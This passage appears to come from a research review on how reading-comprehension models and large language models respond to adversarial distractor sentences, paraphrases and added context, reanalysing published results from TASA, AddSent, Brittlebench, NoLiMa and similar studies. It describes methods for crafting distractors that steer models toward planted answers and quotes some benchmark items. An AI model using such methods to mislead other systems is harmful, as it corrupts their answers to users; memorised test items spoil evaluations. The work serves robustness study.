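|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 137 | 88.2 → 50.9 | 27.3 | 94.0 → 65.5 | 16.6 | 76.0 → 49.4 | 7.5 |
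| Natural Questions | 153 | 79.3 → 55.3 | 7.8 | 83.1 → 64.8 | 4.7 | 68.8 → 49.6 | 2.7 |
| HotpotQA | 232 | 75.7 → 39.1 | 3.0 | 81.6 → 60.5 | 10.1 | 63.9 → 49.2 | 6.3 |
| NewsQA | 599 | 65.6 → 53.5 | 0.03 | 73.8 → 64.9 | 1.5 | 57.6 → 47.2 | −0.5 |
| TriviaQA | 784 | 65.4 → 54.2 | 1.8 | 74.4 → 70.0 | −0.4 | 52.9 → 46.5 | −1.2 |

TASA does the most damage in twelve of the fifteen cases, but on NewsQA and TriviaQA its margins are tiny or negative. Its 0.03-point lead over T3 for BERT on NewsQA would probably become a deficit on the whole question set, because TASA could alter only 2,860 of the 4,212 questions, while T3 altered 3,865. If BERT scores its usual F1 of 65.57 on the questions that each attack left unchanged, T3 lowers BERT's F1 on the whole set by 11.1 points and TASA by 8.2.

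Cao and colleagues attribute this to the length of the passages, and their breakdown suggests that the distractor is the part of the attack that stops working. Some NewsQA items carry only a distractor, because the answer sentence has no keyword to replace. BERT's F1 on these is 64.52, about the same as its 65.57 on the unaltered dataset. It scores 47.80 on items with only a rewording and 45.77 on items with both. TriviaQA shows the same pattern, with 64.72 for distractor only, 54.42 for rewording only and 51.73 for both. The three groups contain different questions, so the comparison is only approximate, but most of the drop in F1 seems to come from the rewording.

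One possible reason is that BERT took in at most 384 tokens at a time, so a distractor at the end of a 599-token article would often be cut off or processed separately from the answer sentence. This can't be the whole explanation, because BiDAF took in 800 tokens and its NewsQA score still fell only from its usual 57.64 to 53.78 on distractor-only items.

### How often did the models give the planted answer?

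The paper measures the F1 overlap between each model's answer and the planted answer, averaged over all items with a distractor. It doesn't count how many wrong answers came from the distractor. Some overlap exists even before the attack, perhaps because TASA replaces only the answer's content words and keeps the small words. The table compares each model's answers on the original and attacked passages.

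| Overlap with the planted answer (F1) | BERT | SpanBERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 15.08 → 39.19 | 16.06 → 33.20 | 12.68 → 26.34 |
| HotpotQA | 20.38 → 36.15 | 21.71 → 38.09 | 16.76 → 27.80 |
| NewsQA | 14.40 → 20.95 | 16.54 → 20.92 | 12.80 → 16.69 |

Cao and colleagues point out that the overlap between the models' answers and the planted ones after the attack is close to the drop in the models' scores. They conclude that the distractors draw the models to the planted answers. The rise in overlap measures this effect better than the final level does. For BERT on SQuAD, overlap rises by 24 points, while F1 against the right answer falls by about 39 points on the same items. If every answer either copied the planted one in full or overlapped with it only as much as before the attack, about 28% of BERT's answers would be copies.

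The distractor misleads BERT directly in many cases, but in a good share of its errors BERT gives an answer other than the planted one. In the stadium example, the right answer is 2014 and the planted one is "2 June 2013", but BERT answered "May 21, 2013", a date from the original passage. On HotpotQA, the overlap rises by 16 points while the score falls by about 37. By contrast, nearly all the errors that Jia and Liang traced under AddSent came from the added sentence.

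Another test left the right answer in the distractor, so a model answering from either sentence would be scored as correct. BERT's F1 on SQuAD was then 68.91 instead of 50.87, so about 18 points of the drop depend on the distractor containing a wrong answer.

### Questions that can take both edits

BERT's published F1 scores on SQuAD looked almost exactly additive, but only half of the items in the "both" condition actually carry both edits.

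The paper gives enough detail to calculate BERT's scores on the questions that can take both edits. The item counts imply that there are about 4,796 of these (8,709 + 5,646 − 9,559). Cao and colleagues also give BERT's scores on the questions that can take only one edit. Those questions should be the same, apart from some random choices, whether or not the attack also includes the other edit, so their contribution can be subtracted from the averages.

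| Condition, same 4,796 questions | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor only | 71.6 | 60.3 |
| Rewording only | 68.4 | 54.7 |
| Both | 33.0 | 22.8 |

Either edit alone lowers BERT's F1 to about 70, and the two together lower it to 33. The paper doesn't report BERT's unaltered score on these questions. If it matches the whole-dataset average of 88.2, the additive expectation is 51.8 and the multiplicative expectation is 55.5. The interaction, measured against the additive expectation, is then about +19 points. The +8.5 calculated earlier is the same effect averaged over all 10,570 questions, more than half of which can't be given both edits.

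The result hardly depends on the unaltered score. Even if BERT had answered all of these questions perfectly before the attack, the additive expectation would be 40, which is 7 points above its actual score. In exact match, the additive interaction disappears only if the unaltered score was above 92, compared with an average of 80.9. The multiplicative expectation is higher than the observed score for any unaltered score.

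Faulty items can't explain the result either. Based on the human evaluation, perhaps 73% of the items with both edits are sound. Even if BERT scored 0 on the others, its F1 on the sound ones would be about 45, below the additive expectation of 51.8. Correcting the two single-edit scores for faulty items would raise that expectation and widen the gap.

TASA's distractor is not especially strong by itself. BERT scores 70.91 when TASA adds only a distractor, but 64.58 on AddSent's items, even though TASA tailors its distractor to BERT. The two sets contain different questions, but the result fits the word counts in the Tesla example, where the distractor shares fewer words with the question than the answer sentence does until TASA rewords the answer sentence.

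### What the search adds

This is much stronger evidence of compounding than anything in Maharana and Bansal's results, but it addresses a different question. Their interaction compares the average effects of fixed procedures, whereas TASA chooses the distractor after rewording the passage and tests each candidate on the reworded version. In the "distractor only" condition, it tests the candidates on the original wording, so the distractor is often different from the one in the "both" condition.

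A made-up case shows how this can change the result. Suppose the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.90 on the original passage and 0.70 after the rewording, and TASA has two distractors to choose from.

| Probability of the right answer | No distractor | With distractor A | With distractor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Reworded | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

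TASA selects distractor A for the original passage and distractor B for the reworded one. If the effects of the two separate attacks simply added, the combined result would be 0.55 + 0.70 − 0.90 = 0.35. The combined attack reaches 0.20, so the edits appear to reinforce each other. Had the experimenter kept A in both conditions, the combined result would have been 0.45, which is less harm than expected. The interaction between B and the rewording is real, but the search selected that pair over A and the rewording, which don't reinforce each other.

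The attack also does more damage when it has more possible edits to choose from, whether or not the edits interact. TASA lowers BERT's F1 on SQuAD to 56.35 with synonyms from the paraphrase database alone, to 54.12 with WordNet alone, and to 50.87 with both. Cao and colleagues also found that keeping more candidates at each step strengthened the attack, with little further gain beyond five. The ranking of the keywords matters less, since replacing them in random order still lowers F1 to 52.32.

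The combined attack has two rounds of search and each single attack has one, so some of the 19 points probably come from the extra round. The experiment doesn't control for this. A simple control would be to choose the rewording and the distractor separately, each against the original passage, and then put both into the same item. The difference between that score and TASA's would show how much the attack gains by adapting the second edit to the first. Any remaining interaction would be easier to compare with Maharana and Bansal's.

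Cao and colleagues also don't report how one model does on items fitted to another. Their results suggest that the choice of attack affects which model looks weaker. On SQuAD, TASA lowers F1 by 37 points for BERT and 27 for BiDAF, while TextFooler lowers it by 10 for BERT and 19 for BiDAF. They released code that can score a trained model on a file of attacked items, but they have published only some of the items. If the passages fitted to BERT lowered SpanBERT's score almost as much as passages fitted to SpanBERT did, the two models would share the weakness. If SpanBERT answered most of them correctly, the search would mainly have found quirks of one trained copy of BERT.

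## Does the combination still lower the scores of large language models?

Researchers who combine changes in tests of large language models mostly use exam questions and maths problems rather than passages. The added text is usually background detail or an extra wrong option, not a sentence written to look like the answer. This makes the combination milder than the one Maharana and Bansal tested, and milder still than Cao and colleagues' fitted attack. In most published cases, it still lowers scores more than either change alone, and the total drop is usually about the sum of the separate drops.

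### One model rewrites and another judges

The fullest set of results comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested six models that were current in early 2024. Their method, meta probing agents, uses GPT-4-Turbo in two roles. One copy rewrites a question, and another compares the new version with the original and decides whether both test the same knowledge. If it answers no, the first copy tries again. There are five kinds of change:

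- rewording the question
- rewording the answer options
- shuffling the options
- adding background that is relevant but doesn't help
- adding a fifth option that is plausible but wrong

The fifth option is the change most like a distractor, because it competes with the right answer. The school maths problems in GSM8K and three puzzle tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection have no answer options, so the only changes made to them are the reworded question and the added background.

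In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, uses four to bake muffins and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. In the altered version, she has a small farm with various animals, eats a hearty breakfast and bakes four muffins that "each require one egg". The answer is still $18, but the reader now has to work out how many eggs the muffins take, which the original stated.

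With both changes, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.22% to 88.50%, and that of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, fell from 61.56% to 47.18%. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell only from 52.92% to 51.50%, about as much as scores vary between repeated runs.

An appendix gives three of the models' scores under each change alone, which is enough to calculate an interaction. (It labels the changes only by number. The columns below assume that the second is the added background, because its MMLU scores match those listed under that change in another table.)

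| Test and model | Unaltered | Reworded | Background added | Both | Additive expectation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo | 95.22 | 90.83 | 91.66 | 88.50 | 87.27 | −1.23 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.71 | 74.98 | 74.07 | 71.54 | 71.34 | −0.20 |
| GSM8K, Gemini-Pro | 22.97 | 23.58 | 22.52 | 20.39 | 23.13 | +2.74 |
| Puzzles, GPT-4-Turbo | 88.53 | 89.60 | 89.47 | 87.78 | 90.54 | +2.76 |
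| Puzzles, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.67 | 52.27 | 48.40 | 49.73 | 46.00 | −3.73 |
| Puzzles, Gemini-Pro | 65.47 | 66.93 | 61.73 | 60.00 | 63.19 | +3.19 |

The combined score is the lowest in five of the six rows, but three of the interactions are positive and three are negative. Most are small compared with the noise. Over three runs, the standard deviation of the combined scores ranged from 0.9 to 2.9 points for these models. Only GPT-3.5-Turbo's interaction on the puzzles is more than twice the matching standard deviation, and there the rewording seems to have reversed some of the drop caused by the added background.

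Gemini-Pro's maths scores deserve little weight. When Zhu and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on the altered problems rose from 20.39% to 75.28%. Most of its failures without examples therefore can't have been due to the rewording or the added background.

### Five changes to exam questions

Zhu and colleagues applied all five changes to each MMLU question. They also tested the changes in three groups, which allows a similar comparison for all six models. The last two columns give the sum of the groups' separate drops and the drop under all five changes.

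| Model | Unaltered | Reworded and shuffled | Background added | Wrong option added | All five changes | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.40 | 75.18 | 81.48 | 81.42 | 68.86 | 15.12 | 15.54 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.12 | 61.02 | 67.39 | 64.61 | 56.15 | 11.34 | 11.97 |
| Gemini-Pro | 67.04 | 59.53 | 66.27 | 62.77 | 55.55 | 12.55 | 11.49 |
| Yi-34B | 67.31 | 60.01 | 66.10 | 64.50 | 63.30 | 11.32 | 4.01 |
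| Mixtral-8x7B | 66.49 | 61.18 | 66.01 | 61.64 | 55.24 | 10.64 | 11.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.85 | 54.54 | 57.60 | 54.23 | 49.70 | 4.18 | 7.15 |

For four of the models, the joint drop is within about a point of the sum. Yi-34B is a strange exception: it scored 3.3 points higher with all five changes than with the rewording and shuffling alone. It did not show this pattern on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where its joint drop was 12.75 points and the sum was 12.04.

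Llama 2 70B is the only model whose joint drop clearly exceeds the sum on both tests, by 3.0 points on MMLU and 2.8 on ARC-Challenge. It is also the weakest of the six models on both tests. The other models' joint drops on ARC-Challenge differ from the sum by 1.3 points or less.

Some of the drop in scores from adding a fifth option may come from guessing. Suppose Llama 2 70B answers some MMLU questions correctly without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest. To score 56.85, it would have to guess on about 57.5% of the questions. A fifth option cuts the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 20%, which would lower its score by 2.9 points, close to the 2.6 it lost. By the same calculation, GPT-4-Turbo would lose about 1 point, but it lost 3.0, so it must have chosen the new option on some questions that it had answered correctly before. These figures are rough because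 models don't guess evenly among options.

Zhu and colleagues also added the changes one at a time, first rewording the question, then adding background, then adding a wrong option. The accuracy of all six models fell as the changes accumulated, on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The changes compound only in the weakest sense, that each further change lowers accuracy some more.

### Memorized questions

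A model may have seen the public test questions during training. If it has memorized a question, rewording that question could lower the model's score by removing the cue for recall, even if the model would understand a new question in either wording.

Zhu and colleagues favour this explanation. They had experts write 30 new reasoning questions, and GPT-4 scored 60% on both the original and the altered versions. Its answer changed from right to wrong on one question (3%), so it must have changed from wrong to right on another.

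This fits with memorization, but the sample is only 30 questions. GPT-4-Turbo's 6.7-point drop on GSM8K would be just two of them, and the result is compatible with a true drop of up to about 9 points. The check makes a drop as large as the 15.5 points on MMLU less likely for new questions, though MMLU tests knowledge more than reasoning.

Some GSM8K items are also faulty. In one, a runner who takes 40 seconds improves his speed by 10%, which would cut his time to about 36.4 seconds, but the recorded answer is 36. Zhu and colleagues suspect memorization partly because GPT-4-Turbo often gave plausible answers to ambiguous questions in their original wording.

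Memorization would affect the interaction as well as the separate drops in score. If rewording and added background can each disrupt a memorized answer, a model will miss many of the same questions under each change. These shared failures lower the interaction, so a test on memorized questions could understate how much the two changes compound.

### Paraphrases on newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested more recent models in Brittlebench, whose October 2026 version covers GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, and open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Brittlebench has four families of changes:

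- Word-level changes include typing errors, missing small words, and split or merged words.
- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases use near-synonyms, new syntax or free rewording.

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The table gives accuracy averaged over six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and ARC, with no worked examples in the prompt.

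| Model | Unaltered | Near-synonyms | New syntax | Free rewording | Explanatory paraphrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 78.56 | 78.26 | 78.71 | 77.08 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 69.14 | 68.31 | 69.42 | 69.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 81.08 | 81.04 | 81.30 | 81.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 78.30 | 77.90 | 78.08 | 77.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 75.15 | 74.53 | 75.67 | 75.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 65.58 | 65.53 | 65.83 | 64.53 |
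| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 66.59 | 67.04 | 66.81 | 66.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 46.21 | 45.26 | 46.71 | 45.29 |

Paraphrases lowered most of these models' scores by about a point or less, and raised the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models. Typing errors lowered the score of every model in the table by between 4 and 10 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to paraphrase, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewording them in more standard language. Choosing between these explanations would require paraphrases written by people.

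GPT-5 is the exception, with a drop of 4.6 to 5.7 points. But adding a persona to the prompt also lowered its score by 4.0 points, and adding extra spaces to the punctuation lowered it by 3.7. Such similar losses from such different changes suggest that something other than the new wording contributed to the drop. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning, so its usual settings might give a different result.

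The effect of a paraphrase can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Near-synonyms raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 1.9 points when the prompt had no worked examples and lowered it by 3.8 points when the prompt included them.

Here too, a steady average can hide changes in individual answers, which Romanou and colleagues measure by splitting the variance of the results into two parts. If $p_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly, the split is equivalent to

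$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The left-hand term of the sum reflects how much questions differ in difficulty, and the right-hand term reflects how often the result changes between versions of the same question.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in their original wording and 80 after a paraphrase. If they are the same 80, none of the variance comes from the wording. If the model instead misses ten questions it had answered correctly and correctly answers ten it had missed, 20 questions have $p_i = 0.5$. The right-hand term is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is 31% of the total variance of 0.16, although average accuracy is still 80%.

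Changes to the prompt account for roughly half of the variance for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares cover all four families of changes, including the harsh ones, so they don't measure sensitivity to paraphrase alone. They also include chance variation, because each version was run only once, and Romanou and colleagues treat them as upper limits.

### Pairs of changes on Qwen3-8B

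Brittlebench tests paired changes on one model, Qwen3-8B, using MMLU. Romanou and colleagues apply one change, then apply another to the result, making sure the second doesn't overwrite the first. Most pairs lower accuracy further than single changes do, in some cases by as much as about 45%, and the two changes in a pair rarely offset each other.

Reversing the order of the same two changes can also alter scores substantially. One possible reason is that a model asked to paraphrase a sentence full of typing errors may correct some of them, while errors added after paraphrasing all remain.

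A drop of 45% doesn't by itself show that the changes reinforce each other, because Romanou and colleagues compare the pairs with single changes, not with the sum of the two drops, and some single changes already cause large drops. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score by an average of 16.5 points across the six tests. Paraphrases lowered it by less than a point, so the worst pairs probably involve changes like the quotation marks rather than paraphrases.

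The discussion of the grid doesn't single out any pair that joins a paraphrase with added context. Even such a pair would only loosely resemble a combined item, because a persona or an emotional phrase doesn't look like an answer. Like a combined item, the explanatory paraphrase in the table above adds text as well as new wording. It lowers Claude Opus 4.5's score by 1.6 points, compared with 0.4 or less for an ordinary paraphrase, but it lowers the scores of GPT-5 and two of the Qwen models slightly less than some ordinary paraphrases do.

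Brittlebench also reports results for code and maths problems under the label "all perturbations", but these are averages across separate perturbations, not scores with the perturbations combined. For example, Qwen3-32B's 41.45 on GSM8K is the mean of its scores with word-level changes (50.17), padding (20.47) and augmentation (53.72).

### Odd instructions and harmless details

Chatziveroglou and colleagues tested a true combination, but neither of its parts is a paraphrase. In one of their GSM8K problems, Claire makes a three-egg omelette every morning, and the question is how many dozens of eggs she eats in four weeks. One part adds details describing her as "a fitness enthusiast" who believes in a protein-rich breakfast. The other is an odd instruction to add the name of a colour before every adjective. The answer is seven dozen in every version.

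Each tested model added the details to its own problems and was told not to change any existing words. The models were therefore tested on different texts, and a weak model may have damaged its own questions. Some additions may also have helped the models find the answer. For example, the paper's version of Claire's problem ends with an instruction to consider her daily consumption and the number of weeks, which nearly describes the solution.

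The joint drop is 66% larger than the average of the two separate drops, but this figure depends heavily on one model. The published averages weight all thirteen models equally, and Command R+ lost 41 points under the combination after losing about 11 under each part. Without it, the average joint drop is 10.6 points and the average separate drops are 8.3 and 6.7, so the joint drop is 41% larger than the average of the two.

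Only four of the thirteen models lost more points when distractors and paraphrases were combined than the sum of their losses under each alone. GPT-4o is one of them, but only because it missed one more question out of 56. Claude 3 Opus lost 14.3 points against a sum of 7.2, a difference of four questions. Since the conditions used different questions, differences this size could easily come from which questions were sampled.

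The odd instructions sometimes improved an answer. In one problem, Walt walked 4 miles on Monday, six times as many on Tuesday, and 41 in total by the end of Wednesday. A model first answered 11 miles for Wednesday. When told to end every sentence with an exclamation mark, it wrote out the steps and got the correct answer, 13. Chatziveroglou and colleagues noticed such unprompted step-by-step reasoning with both kinds of addition, which may be one reason why the combined drop was smaller than the sum of the separate drops.

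Large amounts of unrelated text lowered accuracy far more. When documents such as Wikipedia pages and financial statements filled up to 90% of a model's context window, accuracy fell by an average of 56 points across the ten models tested. Chatziveroglou and colleagues did not include this condition in the combination.

### The separate changes since 2025

Small models still lose several points on reworded questions. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, two models with about 7 billion parameters each answered ARC questions that the other had reworded, with the answer options unchanged.

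| Model answering | Test | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Using a different model to write the paraphrases prevents a model from benefiting from its own style. But it also means Qwen and Mistral were tested on different rewordings, so the table can't show which is more robust. A manual inspection found that some paraphrases had added or lost information, and some of the 6 to 10 points must come from these. Rewording also corrected some wrong answers, though less often than it made right ones wrong.

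Golsefid's August 2026 study tested four models on reworded maths problems and on problems with irrelevant but plausible sentences added. Its main score, called stability, is an accuracy that gives more weight to heavily altered items:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the answer to item $i$ is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $m_i$ is the share of the text that changed. The last column below gives the expected score on a combined test, assuming that the separate drops add and that stability is comparable with ordinary accuracy. This column isn't in the study.

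| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Stability, reworded | Stability, irrelevant sentences | Additive expectation for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 69.1 |

Rewording lowers every model's score by less than 4 points, and irrelevant sentences also have little effect on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini loses 21 points when those sentences are added, while the weaker Phi-4-mini loses none, so general ability doesn't fully predict resistance to added text. Golsefid also tested how severe the changes must be before a model falls below 80% of its accuracy on unaltered text. No model fell that far at any of the five levels of rewording, but GPT-4o-mini did with irrelevant sentences at the mildest level.

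The study has no items with both changes. If combining them did extra harm to a model like o4-mini, its combined score would be clearly below about 95. But with only 100 original problems, an interaction of 2 or 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

None of these studies covers a model released since mid-2026, so the evidence doesn't show how combined changes affect the strongest current systems. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the newest models here with paraphrase scores, on one change at a time. Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.2 in all four conditions, but with learner English and typing errors instead of paraphrases and distractors.

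## Do the failures show that models match words instead of understanding the text?

Maharana and Bansal concluded from the drop in scores they measured that RoBERTa, despite its pretraining, was "shallow and over-stabilized to textual patterns like n-gram overlap". An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. On this view, the model picks a sentence because it repeats words from the question, whether or not the sentence answers it.

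The evidence supports a weaker claim, that shared words strongly affect which part of the text a model takes its answer from. But models also answer many questions correctly without shared words, and added text can cause errors even if it has no words in common with the question.

### What word matching predicts

If $Q$, $A$ and $D$ are the content words of the question, the answer sentence and the distractor, the overlap difference in the earlier tables is

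$$\Delta = |Q \cap A| - |Q \cap D|.$$

If a model matches words, its errors should follow $\Delta$. It should fail most often on items with a negative $\Delta$, and items with the same $\Delta$ should be about equally hard, regardless of how that difference arose. This is a stricter test than a lower average because it specifies which items the model should fail, so Maharana and Bansal's averages can't settle the matter. The closest the early studies come to item-level evidence is Jia and Liang's finding that questions models still answered correctly under AddSent were about twice as likely to share a four-word run with the passage as questions they got wrong.

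Two of the published examples show how the difference can change. The first question is "What is the steam engine's thermodynamic basis?" The answer sentence describes the Rankine cycle as "the fundamental thermodynamic underpinning of the steam engine", while the distractor contains the phrase "the air engine's thermodynamic basis". The second example is the Normandy question. Its other published rewording, "Where does Normandy exist?" (spelling corrected), gives the same counts as the rewording worked through earlier.

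| Item | Shared with answer sentence | Shared with distractor | Overlap difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine, distractor only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Steam engine, "thermodynamic" also replaced in the answer sentence | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Normandy, distractor only | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Normandy, question also reworded | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The replacement of "thermodynamic" is hypothetical, but PerturbAnswer could make it. According to an appendix, the method replaces only verbs, adverbs and adjectives, so it could not replace the other two shared words, "steam" and "engine". If a sentence shared only nouns and names with the question, the method would not change the overlap.

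The two items suggest a reason why rewording the answer sentence may strengthen a distractor while rewording the question may weaken it. This is an inference from the definition, and no one has measured it. Rewording the answer sentence changes only $|Q \cap A|$, and can only reduce it unless a synonym occurs in the question. Rewording the question changes both terms. If each content word of the question disappears with probability $p$, and the new words match nothing, the expected difference afterwards is $(1-p)\Delta$. Distractors copied from the question often start with a lead, and rewording the question would shrink that lead on average. If half the question's words disappeared, a lead of two words would fall to one on average.

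This assumes that the program builds the distractor from the original question. The directions agree with the SQuAD interactions calculated earlier, which were positive for the reworded answer sentence and negative for the reworded question. However, those two tests also used different numbers of distractors.

### Deleting the shared words

Cao and colleagues tested word matching more directly before they built TASA. They took questions from SQuAD's validation set and deleted words from the answer sentence, but kept the answer, the question and the rest of the passage unchanged. They divided the words shared by that sentence and the question into names, other content words, and function words such as "in" and "the". Then they deleted either one group or everything in the sentence except that group and the answer.

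One question asks which city the Moscone Center is located in, and the answer is "San Francisco". With only the shared content words left, the answer sentence reads "was located San Francisco". The table gives the change in F1.

| Change to the answer sentence | BERT (88.23 unaltered) | BiDAF (75.97 unaltered) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared names deleted | −4.17 | −6.27 |
| Other shared content words deleted | −16.71 | −24.46 |
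| Shared function words deleted | −3.18 | −3.55 |
| Only shared names kept | −15.90 | −18.03 |
| Only other shared content words kept | −1.81 | +4.28 |
| The same content words, shuffled | +2.94 | +10.46 |
| Only shared function words kept | −22.34 | −22.72 |

BERT does almost as well on these fragments as on whole sentences. The shuffled row shows the best result among several random orders, so it exaggerates how well the models cope with shuffling. Taken at face value, it would suggest that word order hardly matters either, and that counting single words is a better measure than counting longer n-grams.

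Cao and colleagues conclude that both models can answer from the shared content words alone. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that the models need those words. BERT still scores 71.5 F1 when they are deleted, about four-fifths of its usual score. Deletion can also remove information along with the overlap. If a passage says that Leeds defeated Hull and "defeated" is deleted, a reader who understood everything else still couldn't tell who won. Some of the 16.7-point drop must come from cases like this.

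The small loss from deleting names is more worrying. BERT usually still answers correctly when the sentence no longer mentions the thing that the question is about. Distractors exploit exactly this, since they change the name and keep much of the remaining wording. An overlap difference that gave names less weight might therefore predict errors better than a plain count. (The averages include questions with no shared name, which lose nothing from the deletion, so the loss on the affected questions is larger than 4 points.)

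Researchers had already found similar behaviour in related tasks. In HANS, a 2019 test set, models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in pairs such as "The judge was praised by the senator" and "The judge praised the senator". Models often accepted the false inference because nearly all the words matched. PAWS, also from 2019, tested paraphrase detection in a similar way, with pairs such as "flights from Rome to Oslo" and "flights from Oslo to Rome".

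### Paraphrases that avoid chosen words

In principle, a paraphrase can remove shared words without removing the information. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, tried this on 1,000 SQuAD questions. They deleted each word of the passage in turn to see how much the model's prediction depended on it. Then they used a paraphrasing program to rewrite the text without the five words the prediction depended on most.

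F1 fell from 89.96 to 84.55. Many of the excluded words also occurred in the question, as the word-matching account predicts. Ordinary paraphrases, which excluded no words, had not greatly increased errors, so the choice of words seems to matter more than the rewriting.

But excluding words also makes it harder to write a faithful paraphrase. In the published example, the question asks who led the Broncos, an American football team, with 105 receptions. The original says that Demaryius Thomas did, and that Emmanuel Sanders caught 76 passes. The paraphrase omits the 105 receptions, and the model switches its answer to Sanders. Wu and colleagues had people check 100 passages with ordinary paraphrases, 83% of which kept the original meaning, but they report no such check for the paraphrases written with words excluded. The 5.4-point drop therefore reflects missing facts as well as reduced word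 overlap.

The overlap difference compares sentences, but in the same example Thomas and Sanders appear in a single sentence. It therefore can't explain why the model chose one name over the other.

### Long texts with few shared words

For large language models, researchers have mostly studied word overlap in much longer texts. NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) hides one relevant sentence (the "needle") in a long irrelevant text and minimizes the words the needle shares with the question. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden.

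Small models do badly on tests that combine adversarial distractors with paraphrases. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports accuracy for two of them, along with their results on an ordinary long-context question-answering task.

| Model | NoLiMa, 4K tokens | NoLiMa, 32K tokens | Ordinary task, 4K | Ordinary task, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
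| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 17.2 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6 | 4.0 | 85.2 | 75.4 |

As the context grows from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B loses about half of its NoLiMa score but only a ninth of its score on the ordinary task. Length alone can't explain the difference. Low word overlap is one possible reason, but NoLiMa also often requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs need such knowledge.

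Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain all the failures. The 2026 study also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7 to 56.5 by adjusting how the model handles word positions. This change adds no geographical knowledge, so many of the original failures were probably failures to find or use the needle. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa in a way that could separate these problems. Models must cite the sentences they used, and some versions add a second sentence that explicitly states a fact, which either agrees with or contradicts world knowledge. If a model cites the right needle but answers wrongly, it has found the evidence but failed to make the connection.

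### Distractors around a reworded needle

Chroma, which sells a search database and so stands to gain if long prompts work poorly, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Claude 4 family. It wrote eight needles for each of two questions and hid them in essays by the programmer Paul Graham or in scientific papers, at eight text lengths and eleven positions. It measured each needle's similarity to its question by comparing their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. For the question about the essays, the similarities ranged from 0.445 to 0.775.

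Accuracy fell faster for the less similar needles as texts got longer. In short texts, most models found even those needles, so they could make the connection without close similarity. Embeddings reflect meaning as well as wording, so these results are only indirect evidence about shared words.

In a separate experiment, Chroma took one needle for each question and wrote four distractors for it. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle shares four of the question's six content words ("best", "writing", "college" and "classmate") but replaces "advice" with "tip" and "got" with "received". Three of the four distractors keep "advice" and "got", which makes the test a mild version of a combined item. The counts below come from the printed sentences.

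| Distractor | Why it doesn't answer the question | Words shared with the question | Overlap difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tip came from a professor | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | It was the worst advice | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | The classmate was from high school | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | The writer no longer thinks it was the best | 6 | −2 |

One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, especially in long texts. When the needle was hidden in scientific papers, the wrong answers came most often from distractors 2 and 3. Word counts explain why those two would mislead models more than distractor 1, but they predict that distractor 4 should be the worst. Perhaps "but not anymore" is an easy signal to notice. (This assumes that the charts number the distractors from 1 in the printed order. If they count from 0, the two worst are the last two in the table, which fits word matching better.)

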